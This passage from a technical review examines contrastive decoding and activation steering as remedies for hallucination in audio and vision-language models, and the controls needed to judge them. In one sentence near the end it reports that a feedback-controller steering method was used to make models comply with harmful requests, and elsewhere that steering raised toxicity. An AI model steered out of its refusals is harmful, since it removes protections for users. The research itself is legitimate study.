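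The comparison doesn't prove that changing the first token caused the corrections, because answers whose openings change easily may also be easier to correct for other reasons. A direct test would replace only the first token and then decode normally. The analysis also covers only one model, because the other two made too few errors in the first two categories. Another model might respond to missing audio with a confident guess, and contrastive decoding would then suppress different errors.

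### Right answers that become wrong

Contrast also changes some answers that were right. The *retention rate*, the share of right answers that stay right, was 94.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, 91.1 percent for DeSTA2.5-Audio and 93.8 percent for Audio Flamingo 3. If a is the original accuracy, c the correction rate and r the retention rate, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − a(1 − r).

Audio Flamingo 3 answered 75 percent of the MMAU questions correctly. At the model's average rates, contrastive decoding would correct 17.6 percent of its wrong answers, a gain of 4.4 points, and spoil 6.2 percent of its right ones, a loss of 4.7. The gain and loss nearly cancel, which roughly matches the actual result. At Qwen2.5-Omni's rates, a model with the same accuracy would gain almost 4 points. Spoiling a small share of right answers matters more for a more accurate model because it has more of them to lose.

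However, average rates give only a rough forecast. For Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAR, the same calculation predicts a gain of 3 points, but accuracy rose by 0.2 points with the audio removed and fell by 0.8 points with noise added.

Most of each model's newly wrong answers fell into its usual category of error. Among originally correct answers, 7.2 percent of DeSTA2.5-Audio's became reasoned errors, and 6.1 percent of Audio Flamingo 3's became bare assertions. The wording of such answers would give a user little reason to doubt them.

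A wrong answer that survives contrastive decoding may be more probable than before, less probable or unchanged, but Lin and colleagues report only whether the answer became correct. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to compare the odds of the wrong answer over the right one before and after contrast, or test whether a later hint still changes the answer.

### Profiling errors before using contrast

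Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation, so Lin and colleagues advise developers to run the model normally on a small set of questions with known answers and sort its errors by type before using it. If few of the errors are guesses or claims that audio is missing, contrastive decoding is unlikely to be worth the extra computation. The known answers provide outside information that contrastive decoding lacks.

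A profile from one kind of test may not carry over to another. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) tried the same four methods on 12,000 open-ended questions designed to elicit false claims, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. Audio Flamingo 3 had gained least in the multiple-choice tests, but with the audio removed from the reference, the share of its answers containing unsupported claims fell from 64.2 to 48.9 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni had gained most in those tests, but its share barely changed, from 36.1 to 35.9 percent.

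Differences in scoring may explain part of this reversal. The multiple-choice tests counted a refusal as an error, and contrast helped Qwen2.5-Omni by reducing refusals. Soi and colleagues accept an admission of uncertainty, so fewer refusals bring no direct benefit. Audio Flamingo 3 also made a different kind of error. It often accepted false statements in the question, and a reference given only the question is likely to accept them too, perhaps more readily. Contrast can then correct a confident assertion, because both predictions share the mistake. A useful profile would therefore also check which errors the reference makes.

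The prompts also differed. Soi and colleagues added an instruction to focus on the audio when they used this method, which may account for some of the improvement. Grace and colleagues raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.9 to 67.9 percent on questions about whether a sound was present, without contrastive decoding, just by asking for exactly one word, yes or no.

### Correcting a bias too far

Contrast can reduce a model's bias toward answering yes when asked whether a sound is present, but it can also overcorrect. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio answered yes 82.6 percent of the time, although yes was correct for only half the questions. It also favoured yes for a silent recording, so contrast reduced the bias. At γ = 2, it answered yes 59.6 percent of the time, and accuracy rose from 59.4 to 76.2 percent. At γ = 3, it answered yes 39.0 percent of the time, and accuracy fell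 to 73.8 percent.

When the absent sounds were ones that often occur with those in the clip, contrast at γ = 2 increased correct rejections but slightly lowered accuracy, from 46.9 to 46.0 percent. The model answered "no" more often but did not get better at distinguishing present sounds from absent ones.

*TAD* (Chang, Si and colleagues, 2026) adds a check at the first token. It penalizes "yes" only if replacing silence with the real recording raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by less than a set amount. When the absent sounds were chosen at random, Qwen2-Audio's share of correct rejections rose from 26.6 percent without contrast to 85.8 percent, while its share of correct "yes" answers fell from 92.0 to 84.4 percent. The check didn't prevent overcorrection in a smaller model, Gemma-3n. On a set of everyday audio questions, that model's accuracy fell from 66.2 percent to 55.7 percent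 with ordinary contrast at γ = 2, and to 52.4 percent with the check added.

Pushing away from text can also make a model disregard text that is true. In *CAAD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave an audio model with 8 billion parameters written descriptions of the emotion in a recording. Contrast raised the model's accuracy from 1.1 to 15.0 percent when the descriptions were misleading, but lowered it from 98.6 to 51.4 percent when they were accurate. On a general set of speech tasks, contrast raised the same model's score from 56.8 to 61.8 percent but lowered that of a version with 3 billion parameters from 41.0 to 35.8 percent.

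Chen and colleagues then trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's contrasted predictions, which avoids the double computation when the model is in use. The smaller model scored 54.4 percent on the speech tasks, compared with 50.4 for a copy trained on the larger model's ordinary predictions. With misleading descriptions of emotion it scored 11.8 percent instead of 0.5, but with accurate ones it scored 82.8 instead of 96.9. Training had built the lower reliance on text into the model, so a developer could no longer remove it by setting γ back to 1.

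## Contrastive decoding and objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them, sometimes mention objects that aren't there, such as a fork on an empty table. This error is called *object hallucination*. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attributed it to two biases from training. The models favour objects that are common in their training pictures or that often appear together, and their language component favours familiar phrases. When the researchers added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model increasingly favoured "yellow" and "green".

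Their remedy, *visual contrastive decoding*, takes the reference prediction from a noisy copy of the picture. When noise hides most of the picture, the model's answer should come mostly from patterns it learned in training, so pushing away from that answer should leave what the clear picture supports. They used a guidance weight of γ = 2 and the usual plausibility constraint, which excludes tokens less than a tenth as probable as the top token.

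The main test was POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The object is present in half the cases. Absent objects are chosen at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The method raised accuracy in all 27 combinations of model, picture collection and question type, by up to 5.8 points. It needed no extra training, and other groups soon developed variants with different references.

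### More "yes" answers

Leng and colleagues compared their method mainly with sampling, but their supplement also includes a test with greedy decoding. The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions for which the absent objects were chosen at random. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

| Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
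|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3 | 72.8 | 6.2 |
| Sampling with contrast | 87.7 | 83.3 | 7.8 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| Greedy with contrast | 88.5 | 84.6 | 7.6 |

Contrastive decoding raised accuracy by 4.4 points over sampling but only 1.4 over greedy decoding. Compared with greedy decoding, it also more than tripled hallucinations, meaning "yes" answers about absent objects. Accuracy still rose because the model had often failed to confirm objects that were present, and contrastive decoding made it more likely to answer "yes".

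*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) explained this shift. LLaVA answered "yes" 28.2 percent of the time when given only the noisy picture, compared with 39.2 percent for the clear one. On these questions, the noise mostly hid real objects rather than making the model imagine absent ones. Contrastive decoding pushes the model away from its answers to the noisy picture, which lean toward "no", so it answers "yes" more often whatever the picture shows.

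To test whether a shift toward "yes" alone could raise the score, they built two sham methods that use no contrast. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA with greedy decoding on the COCO image dataset, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
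|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 (39.2) | 85.8 (40.4) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| Visual contrast | 88.6 (46.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6 (40.2) | 86.2 (41.6) | 83.7 (44.0) |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6 (44.2) | 87.3 (46.5) | 83.6 (50.1) |

The second sham beat visual contrast on all three sets. On adversarial questions from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often. Accuracy on those questions fell from 80.9 percent to 78.0 percent with visual contrast and to 76.4 percent with the second sham.

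Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination. The shams alone can't prove that, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. But they show that a higher POPE score isn't evidence of better perception unless we also account for the share of "yes" answers.

### Sampling that becomes greedy

A shift toward "yes" doesn't explain every result. With InstructBLIP, another model that Leng and colleagues tested, "yes" answers about absent objects fell from about 18 to 10 percent on random COCO questions, while correct "yes" answers stayed at 79 percent. But the baseline used sampling, and the plausibility constraint could have produced much of this improvement.

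If a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, sampling will produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model always answers "no", even without the contrast formula.

Yin and colleagues therefore tested the constraint alone. They say it accounts for nearly all of the gain, but their figures support this only on some question sets. On popular GQA questions, LLaVA scored 77.3 percent with sampling, 78.6 with the constraint alone and 78.7 with the full method. On random COCO questions, the scores were 83.6, 85.4 and 87.8, so the constraint accounted for less than half of the gain. The shift toward "yes" probably accounted for much of the rest, since the model answered "yes" too rarely on that set.

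Leng and colleagues' supplement also suggests that the constraint affects scores more than the strength of the contrast does. On the perception questions of MME, a broader test, LLaVA scored between 1,313 and 1,341 as the contrast strength γ varied between 1.25 and 2. Raising the constraint's cutoff from zero to half of the top token's probability increased the score from 1,299 to 1,474.

### What the adjustment does inside the model

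In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined visual contrast and two variants, one that gives the reference a misleading instruction and one that keeps only the parts of the picture the model attends to least. To follow LLaVA's answer as it formed, they converted each layer's internal state into scores for "yes" and "no", as DoLa does for whole vocabularies. They did this for both the clear picture and the reference, and took the difference between the two sets of scores as the contrastive shift at that layer.

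They ran 9,000 POPE questions and examined the model's "yes" answers, of which 3,453 were correct and 257 were wrong. A useful shift would push the wrong answers toward "no" and leave the correct ones alone. From layer 8 of 32, a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal state whether the object was present, but visual contrast hardly used this information. In random pairs of one wrong and one correct "yes", the final shift favoured "yes" less for the wrong one 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The test could have detected a selective effect about 24 times smaller than the average shift.

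Visual contrast locked in errors, pushing 96.5 percent of the wrong "yes" answers further toward "yes". The average push was 3.32 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 28.

The two variants did better, at 64 percent for the misleading instruction and 69 percent for the least-attended parts, so they carry some information about errors. Bendre and colleagues dismiss these results because whether an answer was wrong explains less than 3 percent of the variation in the shift. But only 7 percent of the "yes" answers were wrong, and with so few, a signal of this strength could hardly explain more. The signal is still too weak to correct many errors. With the misleading instruction, the shifts for wrong and correct answers differed by only 0.11, while the model's typical lead for "yes" was 3.16.

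Bendre and colleagues tested whether the differences between questions mattered by replacing each method's shifts with their average, so that every question got the same shift. Accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.5 percent for visual contrast and from 85.9 to 86.4 percent for the least-attended parts, and fell by 0.1 points for the misleading instruction. Greedy decoding scored 85.5 percent.

### Free descriptions and random noise

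POPE allows only two answers, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 pictures. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that is not in the picture. All rows except the first and last use the standard plausibility constraint.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
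| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Least-attended parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The constraint alone is the fairest comparison for the contrast methods, because all three rows use sampling and differ only in the contrast. Every model did 4 to 5 points worse with visual contrast than with the constraint alone. The least-attended variant helped LLaVA slightly and hurt the other two. Yin and colleagues also found that visual contrast made results worse with greedy decoding throughout, raising the figure from 21.6 to 25.4 percent.

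Bendre and colleagues then checked how contrast changed the scores of object words. Among the words that ended up in the descriptions, all three methods raised the scores of absent objects more often than they lowered them, on every model. Counting only these words overstates the problem, because words with raised scores are more likely to be chosen. Among the top ten candidate words at each step, visual contrast on LLaVA raised the scores of absent objects 49.7 percent of the time, about as often as it lowered them.

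Counting how many scores rise or fall can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every score has no effect on the output. A better measure is whether real objects gain more than absent ones. By that measure, visual contrast did almost nothing on LLaVA, with average changes of 0.06 for real objects and 0.02 for absent ones. The least-attended variant favoured real objects on all three models. On LLaVA, for example, the changes were 0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for absent ones.

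As a final check, they replaced the contrastive adjustment on LLaVA with random numbers of similar average and spread. With the substitute for visual contrast, 51.4 percent of descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2 percent with the real adjustment. For the least-attended variant, the figures were 51.5 percent with random numbers and 51.8 percent with the real adjustment. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so their 2-point improvement over the constraint alone is presumably chance, and differences of that size in this test mean little.

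### Controls for a claimed correction

These studies suggest four comparisons that a contrast method should pass before a higher score counts as correction:

- *Greedy decoding, with and without contrast.* Sampling adds errors that any method of sharpening can remove.
- *The same plausibility constraint without contrast*, if the method samples its answers.
- *A constant shift that produces the same share of each answer.* This separates better judgement from a changed preference for "yes".
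- *Random noise of the same size.* If noise does as well, the content of the reference prediction isn't responsible for the gain.

Tests of free descriptions should also check how many objects the descriptions mention, since naming more objects gives a model more chances to name one that is absent. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA continue descriptions of 120 pictures after either a neutral passage or one full of colours and adjectives. The colourful passage raised the share of continuations with an absent object from 20.0 to 31.7 percent. But those continuations also named more objects, and the share of object mentions that were wrong barely changed, from 23.7 to 24.1 percent.

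Work on contrast methods continued after the 2025 critique, often without these controls. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) again reports POPE gains over plain sampling, but applies the constraint only to the contrast methods. *Mask What Matters* (2026) tries to improve the reference by aligning the distortion with objects in the picture.

### Do better references survive?

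*CONCOR* has the best evidence for some of the newer references. Chen and colleagues showed LLaVA 2,000 pictures and asked which one of five objects was in each, so a shift toward "yes" can't explain the results. They also turned off the plausibility constraint. They asked each question with the options in five different orders and counted it as correct if the model chose the right object at least three times.

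The second column shows how often contrast raised the present object's score relative to the average of the absent ones. The last two columns give accuracy, which was 71.1 percent without contrast.

| Reference | Favours present object | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy picture | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Least-attended parts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
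| Most-attended parts | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Visual contrast again fails, and increasing the contrast makes the results worse. The other references seem to help, though not always on other models. With InstructBLIP-7B, using the misleading instruction as the reference lowered accuracy from 47.2 to 41.7 percent, while using the most-attended parts raised it to 71.3 percent.

But the models sampled their answers, with no comparison to greedy decoding. If a reference rates all five objects alike, contrast at γ = 2 squares the model's probabilities and renormalizes them. Suppose the model gives the right object 0.40 and each of the others 0.15. Contrast then raises the right object to 0.64, and the chance of at least three correct draws out of five rises from 32 to 75 percent. Contrast would also "favour the present object" in this case, even though the reference contributed nothing.

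In the same paper's POPE results with sampling, the most-attended reference raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4 to 76.0 percent and lowered wrong ones from 8.1 to 7.0 percent, which a shift toward "yes" alone could not do. But greedy decoding without any contrast did better on both measures, at 76.7 and 5.7 percent, according to Bendre and colleagues' counts for the same model and picture collection. The multiple-choice gains may be real corrections, but confirming that requires a comparison with greedy decoding. In free descriptions, also sampled, the most-attended reference raised the share containing hallucinations from 46.4 to 48.0 percent, while the least-attended one lowered it to 39.0 percent.

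### The audio results under the same controls

Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without contrast in their audio experiments, so Qwen2.5-Omni's large gains can't come from turning sampling into greedy choice. The questions were multiple-choice, so a general preference for "yes" can't explain the gains either.

A different answer bias might explain the gain. Contrast made refusals and hesitant openings such as "Hmm" less likely, and these openings were common in the reference whatever kind of error the main model made. With a noisy recording as the reference, "Hmm" was among the ten most likely first words 99.8 percent of the time. Applying the same penalty to such words for every recording might bring much of the same gain, as a constant did on POPE, and so might an instruction to always choose an option.

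Even if a fixed penalty worked equally well, the corrections could still be real, since guessing can't explain all of them. But that result would show that the model only needed to stop refusing, and that comparing its prediction with a second one was unnecessary. Lin and colleagues tested neither a fixed penalty nor random noise.

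## Activation steering built from the model's own states

Contrast methods change a model's output probabilities, while activation steering changes the numbers the model computes before it reaches those probabilities. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The layer adds its results to a running total, which the model uses after the last layer to score possible next tokens. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so moving the activations along a direction can make a model more truthful, for example, or more likely to refuse requests. A *steering vector* is such a direction, which engineers add to the activations while the model writes.

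Researchers usually build a steering vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. The steered activation is h + mv, where h is the current activation, v is the vector, and m sets the strength.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering works like a change in the model's prior belief. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered as a narcissist or some other persona, and steered the model toward or away from that persona at the same time. At moderate strengths, the log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona closely followed

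am + b + cN^(1−α).

Here N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, and a, c and α are fitted constants. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Setting the formula to zero gives the number of examples needed to overturn the initial leaning, a direct measure of lock-in. If c = 1, α = 0.5 and the correct reading starts with log-odds of −2, four examples are enough to reverse the wrong reading. Steering that lowers the log-odds by another 2 raises the number to 16, so doubling the deficit quadruples the number of examples needed. The formula describes average behaviour with two competing concepts, and it fails at high steering strengths. On some models, such as Phi-4-mini, the steering vectors had no clear effect.

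### Labelled and self-derived directions

A vector made from labelled examples contains information from outside the model. *COMPASS* (2026), for example, uses training problems with known answers and subtracts the model's average activation on those it gets wrong from its average on those it gets right. Such a vector may work poorly on a new question, but the model's interpretation of that question can't change the vector's direction.

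Other methods take the direction from the model's own behaviour or judgments, so steering can reinforce the model's mistakes. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) compares activations after "You are honest" with activations after "You are dishonest", without labelled answers. If a model learned a misconception in training, it will probably state it under the honest prompt too. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) sorts questions into known and unknown by how consistently the model answers them over repeated samples. It then trains the model to answer known questions confidently and to abstain on unknown ones. If consistency is the only test, a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way counts as known.

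A steering direction derived from a model's own states can have a strong effect, but it doesn't necessarily point toward what is right. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to revise their own text and recorded how the activations changed. Adding the average change to a fresh run without the revision prompt reduced toxicity more than the prompt had, at the best layer and strength they tried. But the direction depended on the request. Asking Qwen2.5-7B for toxic revisions raised its toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.78, and changes recorded from such requests also worked as steering vectors.

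### Scaling activations by their present value

AUSteer, a method from Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, combines labels with the model's current state. It selects at most 100 individual activations and replaces each value x with

x + γx = (1 + γ)x,

where γ is a scaling strength, not the guidance weight of the contrast methods.

The researchers use labeled answers to choose which activations to scale. For up to 1,000 questions per task, they run the model on each question twice, once followed by the correct answer and once by a wrong one. They select the activations that are most consistently higher or lower with the correct answer. If an activation is higher in a majority share r of the pairs, γ = αr, and if it is lower in a majority share r, γ = −αr, where the overall strength α is the same for all selected activations.

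Across five sets of commonsense and mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 56.0 to 61.3 percent for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, from 78.2 to 84.0 percent for Gemma2-9B and from 78.6 to 83.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. These figures use the better of two variants for each model. The best earlier steering methods reached 59.5, 82.1 and 80.8 percent, respectively.

Most of this gain depends on using the labels to choose activations. When Feng and colleagues scaled randomly chosen activations, Gemma averaged 79.1 percent, less than one percentage point above the unsteered model. It averaged 82.1 percent when they used the labels to choose activations but added a fixed vector instead of scaling.

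Scaling with a positive γ also can't correct a value with the wrong sign. Suppose a positive value of some activation favours Monday in the meeting example, but its value for this request is −0.2. Adding a fixed 0.5 gives 0.3, which favours Monday. Scaling with γ = 2 gives −0.6, which favours Friday more strongly than before. AUSteer can correct a wrong starting state only if enough of the selected activations still favour the right answer.

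The formula can push an activation toward its value for wrong answers. If an activation is −1 with correct answers and −3 with wrong ones, it gets a positive γ because it is higher with correct answers. At γ = 2, scaling turns −1 into −3. Feng and colleagues say the scaling preserves an activation's sign, but this is true only when γ is above −1. The best values of α in their experiments ranged from 8 to 100, so a negative γ flips an activation's sign instead of shrinking the activation.

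Some of the gain may also come from a changed preference for one answer, as it did with visual contrast. On a set of yes-or-no questions, scaling a single activation raised LLaMA2's accuracy from 70.5 to 74.5 percent. In the researchers' example, the correct answer is yes, and scaling raised the score of "yes" and lowered that of "no", but an activation that favoured "yes" on every question would have had the same effect on this example.

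### A separate vector for each question

Labels play no part in the direction used by Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*. They worked with audio-language models that answer spoken mathematics and science questions. For each question, they run the model once with a short cue to reason step by step and once without it, and subtract the activations at the last token of the prompt:

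v = h(question + cue) − h(question).

While the model writes, the method adds αv to the activations in the last few layers. It then rescales the result to the original length, so that only the direction changes:

h′ = (h + αv) · |h| / |h + αv|.

For comparison, they made shared vectors by averaging the same difference over 100 other mathematics problems, either spoken or written. The table gives accuracy in percent over four benchmarks. All columns include the reasoning cue.

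| Model | Cue alone | Per-question vector | Shared, from speech | Shared, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-mini-3B | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.9 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 35.9 |

The shared vector from text had the largest average gain, 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the per-question vector. So most of the benefit seems to come from a general push toward reasoning, which doesn't require the model's state on each question. The per-question vector was also riskier. On college mathematics it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 65 to 56 percent, while the shared vectors left it at 64 or 65. In a test on Voxtral, accuracy fell rapidly with the per-question vector as α increased, but was more stable with the shared vectors. Ieong and colleagues suggest that large values of α over-amplify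 shifts specific to the input.

If the model misreads a question in the same way with and without the cue, the misreading roughly cancels in the subtraction, so steering leaves it in place, as contrast does with a shared error. But if the cue makes the model commit more firmly to the misreading, v contains part of it, and steering adds more. Only the reasoning can correct the mistake, for example by leading to a contradiction. The researchers did use known answers from a separate set of spoken problems to choose α and the number of layers.

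### Contrast examples from the model's own answers

*Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SIMS, which runs the whole process in cycles. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge ranks them. A learning algorithm then finds a transformation that moves activations away from those of the low-ranked answers and toward those of the high-ranked ones. The next cycle starts with answers from the steered model.

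The standard version of SIMS uses a separate model, PairRM, to compare answers, although Zhu and colleagues describe SIMS as free of external supervision. Only the SIMS-PR variant has the model rank its own answers.

GPT-4o compared Llama-3-8B's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rates were corrected for answer length. Without steering, Llama-3-8B won 2.9 percent of the time. With standard SIMS, it won 11.9 percent after one cycle and 20.1 percent after three, then stayed level through the fifth. With SIMS-PR, its win rate rose from 12.3 percent after one cycle to 20.4 percent after five. Ordinary steering, which learned from the rankings in an existing dataset, reached 18.4 percent.

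These gains depend heavily on a limit of 128 tokens per answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the unsteered model won 20.6 percent of the time, SIMS 26.4 and SIMS-PR 26.9. Without the length correction, the figures were 21.8, 23.7 and 24.4. Some of the improvement at 128 tokens also did not depend on judging the answers, because steering learned from answers marked good or bad at random still won 6.0 percent of the time.

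In the standard version, PairRM can correct a wrong starting state by ranking a better answer higher. SIMS-PR has to rely on the model recognizing good answers better than it writes them, as in the hidden-knowledge account of sharpening. If the same misreading affects both writing and judging, the model ranks the wrong answer first and the next cycle steers toward it. The argument that answers improve with every cycle therefore depends on a reasonably accurate judge.

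On eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and safety, SIMS-PR averaged 62.5 percent, about 3 points above the unsteered model, so the model's own rankings helped overall. The plateau suggests that the loop stayed stable over five cycles. But average scores can't show whether particular wrong answers became harder to reverse. Repeated self-training creates a similar loop in the model's weights.

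### How a misreading could grow

A short calculation shows why feedback of this kind could be a problem. It is an illustration, not a measured result. Let x be the activation along one direction, with positive values favouring Monday and negative ones Friday. If every step multiplies x by 1 + γ, then after t steps

x_t = (1 + γ)^t · x_0.

With γ = 0.2, each step multiplies the leaning by 1.2, so a slight leaning of −0.1 toward Friday grows to −0.62 after 10 steps and −3.8 after 20, without ever changing sign.

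Rescaling the activations to a fixed length after each step stops this growth but not the lock-in. If the rest of the activation, at right angles to this direction, starts with a length of 1, the Friday component is about 10 percent of the total length at first, 53 percent after 10 steps and 97 percent after 20. Capping x directly would limit the leaning but not reverse it.

If a new hint adds an amount u toward Monday, the next value is (1 + γ)x + u. The leaning toward Friday shrinks only if u is greater than γ|x|. When x is −0.1, a hint of just over 0.02 is enough. When x is −3.8, the hint must be about 38 times as strong.

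None of the three methods repeats its scaling in exactly this way. AUSteer scales each selected activation once per token, and the model computes new activations for the next token, so any feedback must pass through the text so far and the model's stored record of it. The per-question vector stays fixed throughout the answer, and SIMS learns a new transformation in each cycle.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether self-derived steering entrenches misreadings. Researchers could take questions that a model misreads, steer the model with vectors from its own state, and measure the odds of the wrong reading and the number of later hints needed to reverse it. Labelled vectors and random vectors of the same size would serve as controls.

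The closest evidence comes from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tested steering a model away from errors. A classifier that used the model's activations ranked a wrong chain of reasoning as more suspect than a correct one about 79 percent of the time, while a classifier that used only the text did so 59 percent of the time. In 65 percent of the wrong chains, the activation classifier flagged an error even though the model had expressed high confidence. Yet steering against the classifier's error direction improved accuracy by at most 4 percent, and strong steering lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6 percent. A model can be wrong in many ways, so steering it away from a typical error doesn't necessarily lead it to the right answer.

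### Recovery from steering

A steered model sometimes returns to its task while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into many separate features. They set the steering strength so that the models' first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

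In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the first attempt 0 points and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4 percent of about 4,900 responses, and in 3.8 percent of all responses the final attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters each improved in this way less than 1 percent of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. Because the larger model also differs in architecture and training, its size may not explain the difference. The count leaves out responses that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart.

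With an added instruction to watch for digressions and return to the subject, Llama-3.3-70B's restarts rose to 31.7 percent and its successful recoveries to 14.8 percent. About half of the restarts led to a better answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction mainly produced more attempts. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction similarly increased restarts but not their success rate.

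Reading its own off-topic text seems to be enough to make the model restart sometimes. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of a derailed answer, it restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded. In matching runs where steering continued, it restarted 2 to 3 percent of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

After a restart, something besides the recent text may help keep the model on topic. With steering still on, text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after a supplied on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 with no passage. The words of the correction may simply be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. Internal mechanisms may also contribute, since switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching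 off random features did not reduce them.

The steering in these experiments came from outside the model and produced obvious nonsense. An answer that moves the meeting to Friday appears to fit the request, so the model's text would contain no comparable sign of an error. The model may therefore recover less often from a misreading it has reinforced itself.

Steering can also make a model correct itself more often. Just after the model made an error, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) subtracted a direction related to whose turn it is in the conversation. Stronger steering increased self-correction up to a point, but on one test, strong steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate from 48.6 to 27.3 percent, and the model sometimes responded to its own text as though a user had written it.

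### Feedback controllers

A simple feedback controller heats a room in proportion to how far the room is below its target temperature. Because the controller supplies no heat at the target, a room that keeps losing heat settles somewhat below the target. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that common steering methods work like this proportional controller as activations pass through the model's layers, and can leave a similar lasting error.

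Their method adds two standard terms. If e is the gap between the target and current activations at a layer, the correction is

K_p · e + K_i · (sum of past gaps) + K_d · (change in the gap),

where the K's are adjustable strengths. The sum keeps growing until the gap closes, which removes the lasting error but can cause overshoot. The last term dampens the overshoot by reacting to how fast the gap changes. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, the proportional term alone left part of the initial gap, adding the sum brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the full controller reached the same point with less overshoot.

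The controller can limit the runaway growth in the calculation above, but it depends on having the right target. The target comes from contrasting sets of examples, and the gap is averaged over those sets, so the controller doesn't check whether the model has understood a particular request. Nguyen and colleagues use the method both to reduce toxic text and to make models comply with harmful requests. If developers took the target from the model's own misreading, the controller would push toward that misreading more persistently because it adds up past gaps.

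### Steering toward a clarifying question

Another safeguard is to detect ambiguity before the model commits to one reading. If a picture shows several men, "What is the man holding?" has no single answer, but vision-language models often pick one man without acknowledging the ambiguity. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) steers models toward either asking which man the user means or giving an answer for each. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between responses that acknowledge the ambiguity and responses that choose one interpretation.

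A simple classifier uses the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the question is ambiguous. If it is, AmbiSteer adds the vector; otherwise, AmbiSteer subtracts the vector to discourage needless questions. The classifier was trained on human-derived labels, and its accuracy was 77.2 percent on the clarifying-question dataset and 93.8 percent on the multiple-answer dataset.

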